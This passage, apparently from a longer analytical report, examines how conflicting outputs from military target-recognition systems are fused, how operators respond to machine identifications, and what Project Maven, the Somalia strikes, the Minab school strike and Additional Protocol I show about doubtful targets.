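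Iranian pilots later said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, though they have an obvious interest in taking credit (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). New Lines Magazine raises two possibilities, that three transponders failed at once or that the Kuwaiti side missed their replies. A single fault on the receiving side would be the simpler explanation, but no published evidence shows which is correct.

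An American F-16 pilot survived after ejecting near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". CENTCOM has not disclosed what the other aircraft's crew or sensors had identified the F-16 as, and its full investigation continues.

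## Combining conflicting outputs

The Gettysburg's crew had to decide for themselves which of several conflicting displays to believe. Software can settle such conflicts by a fixed rule. This is called fusion, and it combines data or labels from several sensors or models into one result.

In the invented scene, the visible-light system was the only one to label the inflatable tank a tank and the only one to miss the truck under the net. A rule that accepts a report from any one system (the any rule) would find the truck but also accept the decoy. A rule that requires all three to agree (the all rule) would reject both. A majority vote gets both right, but only because the visible-light system happens to be the one in error each time.

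### Three voting rules

Suppose three systems each report 90 percent of real targets and 10 percent of non-targets, and their errors are independent. The any rule misses a target only if all three systems miss it, so it misses 0.1 percent of targets (0.1³). But it also reports a non-target if even one system does, so it reports 27.1 percent of non-targets (1 − 0.9³). A majority vote finds 97.2 percent of targets, including 72.9 percent that all three systems report (0.9³) and 24.3 percent that exactly two report (3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

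| Rule | Targets reported | Non-targets reported, independent errors | Non-targets reported, 5% fool all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Any | 99.9% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All | 72.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In the last column, 5 percent of non-targets, perhaps good decoys, fool all three systems, while each system still reports 10 percent of all non-targets as targets. Each system must therefore report about 5.3 percent of the remaining non-targets, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is 0.10. The all rule now has a false-positive rate of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.05, which is about fifty times what it was. Testing each system separately would not reveal this increase.

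On the road where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the all rule with independent errors flags roughly seven military vehicles and one civilian vehicle as military, so 88 percent of its reports are correct. With the shared errors, it flags the same seven military vehicles but 50 civilian ones, and 13 percent of its reports are correct. Shared misses similarly weaken the any rule. If all three systems miss the same 5 percent of targets, and each still finds 90 percent overall, the any rule misses 5 percent of targets instead of 0.1 percent.

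Voting doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a way to match reports. The pickup's labels are "military truck", "car" and "truck", so no exact label has a majority. If "truck" includes military trucks, it wins two to one, but the result loses the word "military". Misaligned cameras may also place one vehicle at two locations, so the votes for it aren't counted together. Someone also has to decide whether a radar gets a vote when trees block its view. If its failure to detect anything counts as a no, a rule that requires every sensor to agree will reject every vehicle the trees hide from the radar.

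The any rule suits tasks in which a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *SpectraSentinel* (Kabir, Rifti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to identify dangerous loads carried by drones, flagging a load as harmful if either a visible-light detector or an infrared one is confident that it is. On validation images, the visible-light detector found 99.8 percent of the loads, and 0.3 percent of its reports were wrong. The infrared detector found 98.8 percent, with 3.1 percent of its reports wrong. The combined rule would keep the confident false alarms of both detectors, but the paper gives no score for it. Some of the paper's figures also need checking, because the infrared detector's F1 score, a kind of average of its precision and recall, is higher than both, which is impossible.

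If the infrared camera is unavailable, the software converts the visible image to greyscale and feeds it to the infrared detector. The rule then combines two outputs that both come from the same camera.

### Bayesian combination

A vote gives a good system and a poor one the same weight. Bayesian combination instead weights each output by how much more often it occurs with a target than without one:

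odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

For the three systems above, a report has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and a failure to report has a ratio of 1/9. On the road with 1 percent military vehicles, the odds before any output are 1 to 99. Three reports multiply those odds by 729, which gives a probability of 88 percent. Two reports and one failure to report multiply them by only 9, which gives 8 percent. A majority vote would therefore report a vehicle that is 92 percent likely to be civilian.

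The method can also use a sensor's failure to detect an object. In the earlier example with 100 tanks and 100 simple inflatables, 18 tanks and about 86 inflatables appear only in the visible-light system's reports. For an object in this group, the lack of a thermal detection lowers the chance that it is a tank from 50 to 17 percent.

Combining the reports correctly requires the base rate, each system's error rates under the conditions of use, and how often the systems err together, which is the hardest to obtain. If 5 percent of non-targets fool all three systems, three reports of a target multiply the odds by 0.729 ÷ 0.050, or about 14.5, instead of 729. The probability that the object is a target is then 13 percent, while software that assumes independence would display 88 percent.

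The right way to combine confidence scores also depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose half the vehicles are tanks and two well-calibrated systems each give a vehicle a "tank" score of 0.8. If their evidence is independent, the odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and the probability is 0.94. If the second system is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.8. Averaging gives 0.8 in both cases, which is correct for copies but too low for independent systems. The low effective number of voters among related models suggests that most real pairs fall somewhere in between.

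### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

A Bayesian program has to divide all its probability among the possible answers. Dempster-Shafer theory lets each source distribute a total mass of 1 over sets of answers, without having to divide a set's share among its members. A radar system might give 0.6 to "truck" and 0.4 to "any vehicle", and the 0.4 does not count against a truck because a truck is a vehicle.

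Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two sources and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. It discards the products of contradictory pairs and scales up the rest:

*m*(*A*) = [sum of *m*₁(*B*) × *m*₂(*C*) over all pairs whose overlap is *A*] ÷ (1 − *K*)

*K* is the total that the rule discards. Suppose a visible-light system gives "tank" 0.9 and leaves 0.1 undecided, while a thermal system gives "decoy" 0.6 and leaves 0.4 undecided. "Tank" and "decoy" contradict each other, so *K* is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. This leaves 0.36 for a tank, 0.06 for a decoy and 0.04 undecided. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09. An operator who sees only "tank 0.78" cannot tell that the rule discarded more than half of the combined mass as contradictory.

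The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, describes two doctors diagnosing the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.0001. All other pairs of diagnoses conflict, so *K* is 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001, so the tumour gets a probability of 1. Likewise, if one recognition system scored a vehicle as a bus at 0.99 and a rocket launcher at 0.01, and another scored it as a farm lorry at 0.99 and a rocket launcher at 0.01, the combined score for a rocket launcher would be 1.

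Bayesian multiplication with equal starting probabilities gives the same answer, so the problem is not unique to Dempster's rule. It arises because each doctor gave zero probability to the diagnosis the other favoured, and multiplying by zero always gives zero. If each doctor had moved 0.01 from their favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, meningitis and concussion would each come out at just under 50 percent and the tumour at 0.5 percent. Recognition software can create such zeros by passing on only the two highest scores, or by rounding.

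In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel defends the original result under strict conditions. If both doctors are independent and fully reliable, each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, leaving only the tumour. If their reliability is in doubt, the inputs should reflect that. In one of Daniel's variants, the doctors leave 10 and 14 percent of their belief mass undecided. The two main diagnoses then get 55 and 35 percent, and the tumour gets about 1 percent.

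*Zadeh Example* builds on a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who blamed Zadeh's model of the case. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that only one of the doctors has to be right. The result assigns 98 percent of the belief to "meningitis or concussion", without choosing between them. Critics of Dempster's rule object in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a modified problem and left Zadeh's unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory can determine beforehand whether to trust the rule's result in a given case.

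Haenni did change the problem, as his critics say. But for a recognition system, changing the inputs is the sensible remedy, because no detector is reliable enough to rule out a class completely.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electric circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. The circuit had three lamps and two branches, one for each doctor. Each branch divided its current among the lamps in proportion to that doctor's probabilities, here 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, the lamps received about 45, 45 and 10 percent of the current, the average of the two opinions. They conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. This argument is weak because currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to produce an average, whatever the right way to combine evidence may be. The combined currents also came from a simulation.

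Yager's rule instead moves the contradictory mass to "undecided". In Zadeh's example, this leaves 0.9999 undecided and 0.0001 on the tumour, as Daniel reports. Smets' rule keeps that mass as a separate number, according to *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*. Both rules give an operator little to act on, but they do show that the sources disagreed.

Dempster's rule still requires independent evidence. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, derives the rule from two fairly simple assumptions, but a developer cannot use the derivation to determine whether two particular detectors make the same mistakes. Shafer, in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, writes that the rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and argues that Bayesian updating depends on the same kind of judgement. Daniel gives the example of two military experts who watch an aircraft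 from the same hotel terrace. Their opinions are highly dependent because they share a viewpoint, method and training. The opinions of one expert on the terrace and another at a radar screen some kilometres away come much closer to the independence the rule assumes.

### The West Point ensemble

Averaging the outputs of several models is simpler than any of these calculations. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025) tested it on a military task in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*. They took eight public networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on photographs of armoured vehicles, and then combined the outputs of three of them in an ensemble.

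| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 76% | 78% |
| ResNet50 | 73% | 72% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 84% |
| Average of the three, equal weights | 81% | 72% |
| Average of the three, adjusted weights | 86% | 81% |
| DenseNet, not in the ensemble | 85% | 91% |

The equal-weight ensemble beat all three of its members on the validation images. On the test images, it only tied with the worst of them, and VGG16 alone was 12 points better. The paper's conclusion that the weighted ensemble improves on the individual models therefore holds only for the validation images.

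The study trained on 853 of the collection's 1,066 photographs and tested on a single small batch of the rest. Every test score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 32. If the batch had 32 images, the ensemble got 23 right and VGG16 got 27. The adjusted weights were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so close to equal that they could hardly have changed many labels by themselves. The second ensemble's extra nine points may well come from chance in retraining.

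The study labelled Western-made vehicles "friend" and Warsaw Pact designs "foe", so a model with a perfect score would still label a NATO army's T-72 a foe. Averaging would not have fixed this either. Parrish and colleagues judge the accuracy too low for many combat situations, and suggest that at least 95 percent is needed where the rules of engagement require positive identification. They do not report how often the ensemble's three members disagreed, or whether the ensemble got those photographs wrong.

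### Fusion inside the network

In learned fusion, a single network receives the images from both sensors and combines its internal representations of them before it assigns any label. It learns how to combine them during training, which requires labeled pairs of images taken together in the conditions the system will meet. Recent designs also estimate which sensor to rely on in each part of the scene.

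*EGM-Det* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines visible and infrared data using a gate, a pair of weights that add up to 1 at every location. On a corrected version of the DroneVehicle images, the detector reached 85.6 percent AP, compared with 83.1 for a variant that simply adds the two descriptions. Single-sensor detectors scored 72.0 on visible images and 76.1 on infrared ones. Having both sensors therefore seems to matter more than weighting them, although the single-sensor detectors may differ in other ways too. Three other fusion methods scored slightly higher than EGM-Det on this measure, but EGM-Det was clearly ahead on a stricter one.

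Correcting the labels changed the score more than the gate did. The same detector had scored 80.4 percent when Fan and colleagues trained and tested it on the original labels, some of which marked an object in only one of the two images. The team repaired many of these conflicts and removed cases they could not verify. These changes make the measurement cleaner, but the test may now contain fewer of the scenes where the two sensors are hardest to reconcile.

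*LER-YOLO* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that detects small drones in misaligned pairs of visible and infrared images. The network shifts the visible data to fit the infrared data, estimates the reliability of each location between 0 and 1, and multiplies the visible data by that value. It then weights three sub-networks, which rely mainly on visible data, mainly on infrared data, or on both together. Average precision was 89.7 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for fixed fusion. When the researchers shifted the visible image by a further 5 pixels, both methods scored 87.3 percent.

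The network probably does not adapt to the scene as intended. The infrared sub-network should count for more in the dark, but its measured weight was 0.330 by day and 0.332 in darkness. A version without the reliability estimate scored 89.2, which differs from the full network's score by no more than the variation between training runs. In two of the paper's other comparisons, the default setting scored only 87.6 and 87.8, no better than fixed fusion.

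### Whether learned fusion hides the conflict

A network with learned fusion never produces the separate labels that a voting system could display. For a disputed object, it outputs one box, one class and one score, in the same format as for an object on which the sensors agree.

The training formulas give some idea of what happens to the conflict inside. Hou and colleagues train the reliability *R* at each location partly by minimising

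*R* × *d* − λ × ln *R*

where *d* is the difference between the visible and infrared descriptions and λ is a small constant. Taken alone, this is smallest when *R* = λ ÷ *d*. The estimated reliability is therefore low wherever the two sensors differ, and the network responds by weakening the visible data there. Fan and colleagues instead train their gate to follow two single-sensor detectors, in proportion to their confidence:

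visible weight = visible score ÷ (visible score + infrared score)

If the visible detector scores the inflatable tank 0.93 and the infrared detector scores it 0.02, the target weight for the visible data is 98 percent. The first method would tend to discount the decoy and the second to accept it. If a real truck blends into the road at thermal crossover, the first method would tend to miss the truck and the second to detect it. Neither team tested decoys, and the rest of each network could counteract these tendencies. But two fused systems with the same pair of cameras may well resolve the same conflict in opposite ways, and their operators would see only the fused result.

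Developers could show the operator the conflict. The network of Hou and colleagues already computes a map of where the two images fail to match, and Fan and colleagues train separate visible and infrared detectors that they discard once the fused one is ready. If developers kept those two detectors running, the operator could see "visible: tank, infrared: nothing" beside the fused label, though this would require more onboard computing.

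### Abstention and its price

A system can also abstain, giving no label and either sending the case to a person or taking no action. Disagreement between algorithms is a natural reason to abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a small ensemble that abstains when its members disagree can effectively limit arbitrary labels in medical images.

Suppose the software combines the three systems from the start of this section by reporting a vehicle if all three report it, clearing it if none does, and referring every other case to a person. On the road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, the average results are as follows.

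| | Independent errors | 5% of civilian vehicles fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles reported | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Civilian vehicles reported | 1.0 | 49.6 |
| Vehicles referred to a person | 270 | 143 |

If the errors are independent, a person has to review 270 vehicles to find fewer than three more military ones. At a minute each, that takes four and a half hours. If nobody is available to review them and the system takes no action, it misses 27 percent of the targets, the same share as under the rule that every algorithm must identify a vehicle as military.

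The second column shows how abstention can fail unnoticed. Referrals fall by almost half, which looks like an improvement, but the number of civilian vehicles reported without referral rises from one to about 50.

The radar experiment by Fu and colleagues shows roughly how many correct identifications can be lost by requiring real networks to agree. Their method correctly identified the unfamiliar T-72 in 172 more images than the ordinary network did. A system that gave a label only when both agreed would therefore have made at least 172 fewer correct identifications than their method alone. It would also have avoided some of that method's 110 wrong labels, but the published counts do not show how many.

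## How disagreement affects the decision to engage

For a system to abstain because two models disagree, both outputs must reach the same computer or person. Often they won't, because the second model may be on another aircraft or in last month's software version, or the weapon may carry only one model. The internal designs of most weapons are secret, so the five routes below apply the invented scene to technically possible designs and do not describe known attacks.

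### Five routes to an attack

Suppose a small attack drone carries only the visible-light system, and its operator activates it to attack military trucks on the road, with a score threshold of 0.60. The drone labels the pickup "military truck 0.62" and attacks. The thermal system would have labelled it a car, but the drone has no thermal system, so its log does not record the disagreement. An investigator would find a score above the threshold and a weapon that worked as designed. The operator can stop the attack only if the drone sends video and accepts an abort command. If jamming cuts the link, the last human decision is the activation, which happened before anyone had seen the pickup.

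Disagreement can also arise when one machine hands a target to another. A surveillance drone with the thermal system reports the enemy truck under the net, and an analyst approves an attack on it. The missile flies to the reported position and uses its own visible-light seeker, a camera with recognition software, for the final approach. The seeker can't detect the netted truck. Depending on its design, the missile may then turn away, hit the reported position or search nearby for something that matches. If it searches, it may find the pickup and label it a military truck. A wider search area makes this more likely. If the seeker wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of ten in the area is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. The analyst can prevent the substitution only if the missile sends back an image of the object it has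 selected and waits for a second approval.

With decision support, an operator still approves each attack but may see only part of the evidence. For the pickup, a majority vote would display only "truck". Showing all three outputs would reveal the thermal system's "car", which gives the operator a reason to zoom in and notice the pipes. The operator can refuse the attack in either case, but has less reason to do so when shown only the merged label. However, if the system shows every conflict, an operator who has to examine hundreds of them, as in the earlier road example, may start to dismiss them.

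A software update can change the label of an object that has not changed. Recalibration, for example, could lower the pickup's score below the 0.60 threshold and remove it from the target list. Other updates create new mistakes. Suppose the old and new versions both sort the same 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian, each labels 900 correctly, and they disagree on 100. The new version then corrects 50 of the old version's mistakes and makes 50 new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but a crew that has learned to double-check pickups may now need to double-check vans. The operator can still refuse an attack, but only a crew that knows about the update will know to look for new mistakes. Whoever approves the update can catch these mistakes earlier by running both versions on stored images and examining every object whose label changed.

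Weapons in a group may divide targets badly if they carry different models. Suppose three drones, each with one of the three systems, are set to attack tanks and trucks at a threshold of 0.55, and a position report has removed the friendly carrier from their list. Each drone selects its highest-scoring target. The visible-light drone selects the inflatable tank, and the thermal and radar drones both select the truck under the net. If the group's software detects the overlap, it sends the radar drone to its next choice, the pickup. A supervisor who approves each assignment could stop this, but a map of three drones and three targets would not show that only one drone had labelled the inflatable a tank.

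Larger groups increase the danger if one drone's label is enough for the whole group to act. If ten different models each flagged 10 percent of non-targets as targets, and their errors were independent, about 65 percent of non-targets would be flagged by at least one model.

### How people respond to a machine's identification

A person who can stop an attack still has to notice a reason to stop it. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People can rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies (automation bias), or make the opposite error and reject its advice despite evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

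In the largest military experiment on this question, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

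Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. The analysis combines the time limit and the hidden features into one measure of difficulty, so it can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

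Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because many participants had good reason to take advice. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier group who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians.

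These percentages are shares of all rounds in the comparison, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2 percent chance.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. The table lists 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. In those rounds, someone who was right at first and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. If so, the experiment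 does not establish that people reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this in their statistical model and still found a difference between the groups. They think military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove this, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

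The cadets did respond to information about uncertainty. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. An operator who sees "military truck 0.62" next to "car 0.80" would need similar information about both systems, because the higher score may come from the worse-calibrated one. Neither experiment showed participants two machines that contradicted each other, so the evidence for that case is only indirect. The experiments also did not test whether people overlook a target when a machine reports nothing, as the visible-light system does for the netted truck.

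Studies outside the military suggest that participants' expertise affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

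Greater accuracy may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Better detectors may therefore make fewer mistakes, but operators may be less likely to catch those that remain.

### Project Maven and the strikes in Somalia

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved recognition software, so the public record of Project Maven consists of a few individual cases and one statistical comparison. In one case, in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The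 ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

At Barisha, people and software in effect disagreed about whether a vehicle was there, and the software correctly detected one. The detection could not show who was inside, and the published account does not explain why the commander judged the vehicle hostile.

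Airwars describes another case, in Iraq. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes there. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Neither case shows whether another algorithm would have given a different label.

The statistical comparison concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi's article, published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars in November 2026, compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The table adds deaths per strike.

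| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes with civilian casualties could be chance. If the underlying numbers were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, the share rose by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

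Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that nobody outside the government can tell which strikes used Maven, because that information remains classified. The Intercept article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample.

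Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that AI increased harm either. Adjusting for the number of strikes would not be enough to determine AI's effect on harm, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster and may have caused some of the increase in strikes.

The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, told the reporters that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Intercept (2020) reported the military's position at the time that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. A Pentagon investigation found that the strike that killed them had followed standard procedures (The Intercept,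 2023). Official and independent counts differ so widely that any estimate of AI's effect depends heavily on which count it uses.

Bloomberg's 2024 accuracy figures for Maven are out of date. So are the first models' scores, which Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, puts below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10. Those scores may not apply to Somalia even for the early years, because the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

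### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Earlier counts put the number of deaths at 168 or more. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

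In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the military's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, so what is known about them comes from officials and others familiar with the inquiry.

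These accounts agree that outdated target data was a main cause. According to Just Security, the preliminary finding was a targeting error due to old coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to American reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

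The Maven Smart System passed the old error on by including the site among its recommended targets, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes. The sources also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Some staff had expected it to flag outdated information, 凤凰网 reports, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Three sources told CNN, however, that the target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings were general reminders that did not single out the school.

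The school was already wrongly labelled a military building in the database, and a perfect detector applied to drone video would not have corrected the label. None of these accounts describes image-recognition software making that error. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that investigators examined whether AI models were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. That fairly describes the original error, but it leaves out the staff's misplaced trust in the software, which Bloomberg's sources also describe.

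At Minab, the analyst's note conflicted with the main database, but the decision-makers, like the drone that carries one model, had only one of the two labels. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have found the other label, but they did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts.

No public inquiry appears to document a strike caused by recognition algorithms that gave conflicting labels. The nearest cases are friendly-fire incidents, such as the one involving the Gettysburg, in which a crew's displays conflicted. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because governments withhold much of what their inquiries find, and a weapon with one model leaves no record of how another would have labeled the same scene.

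### Whether machine perception reduces error

The first argument for machine perception is that people are often wrong. The West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and no time limit in practice, yet they misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft. Two F-15 pilots mistook Black Hawks for Hinds, and the crew at Tower 22 overlooked an object on their radar display. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Vincennes's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. The Pentagon started Maven because people who watched drone feeds for hours missed things, as theiceman recounts in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*.

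Software does not tire, and it can examine every frame from many cameras. It could compare new and old satellite images of every site on a target list. Semafor reports that images of Minab showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison. An automatic check might have prevented the strike there, and this is one of the better arguments for machine perception.

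Speed is a weaker argument. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a smaller team also has fewer people to notice a wrong label.

Whether software helps an analyst depends on both its accuracy and the analyst's response to it. With two classes and independent errors,

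change in accuracy = (1 − *h*) × *m* × *r* − *h* × (1 − *m*) × *w*

Here *h* is the share of objects the analyst labels correctly without the software, and *m* is the share the software labels correctly. The analyst switches to the software's label in a share *r* of disagreements where the software is right and a share *w* of those where it is wrong. The first term counts the analyst's mistakes that the software corrects, and the second counts the correct labels that the analyst changes to the software's wrong ones.

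Suppose the analyst is right 84 percent of the time, *r* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.2. Software that is right 60 percent of the time would lower the analyst's accuracy to about 82 percent. Software that is right 95 percent of the time would raise it to about 91 percent, although the software alone would do better. To improve the analyst's accuracy, the software must be right more than about 68 percent of the time. The 84 and 60 percent figures are Bloomberg's from 2024, but the switching rates *r* and *w* are invented, and no published test gives them for Maven.

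To measure the real effect, researchers would have to test the same images with analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software. They would also have to count civilians labelled as targets separately from missed targets. This test would still measure only whether the labels were right. The Barisha detection would count as a success, because the software correctly reported a vehicle.

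## The law on doubtful targets, and what testing can show

The law of war classifies objects by whether they are military objectives and people by whether they are civilians. "Vehicle", the label that Maven's software gave at Barisha, is not one of its categories. The law also has rules for attackers who are unsure which category applies.

### What Additional Protocol I requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) contains the official text. The table applies six of the treaty's articles to the invented scene, on the assumption that the pickup's pipes are for a building site.

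| Article | Rule, in short | Invented scene |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. Direct operations only against military objectives. | The enemy truck is open to attack and the pickup is not. |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. | This protects the pickup's driver. |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use. | This protects the pickup. |
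| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target. Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. | An analyst notices the pipes after launch and must stop the missile if possible. |
| 37 | Do not kill, injure or capture an enemy by feigning protected status. | The inflatable tank and the net are lawful, because the article expressly allows decoys and camouflage. |
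| 36 | When developing or adopting a new weapon, determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. | This applies to a drone that carries the visible-light system. |

The presumption for objects covers only those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. A family car would normally qualify, but an army truck would not. An operator who accepts the thermal system's "car" must therefore start by presuming that the pickup is civilian, while one who accepts "military truck" may see no presumption to overcome. A wrong label can thus remove the protection the rule is meant to give. Anyone who relied only on the outdated military records at Minab would likewise have seen no reason for doubt.

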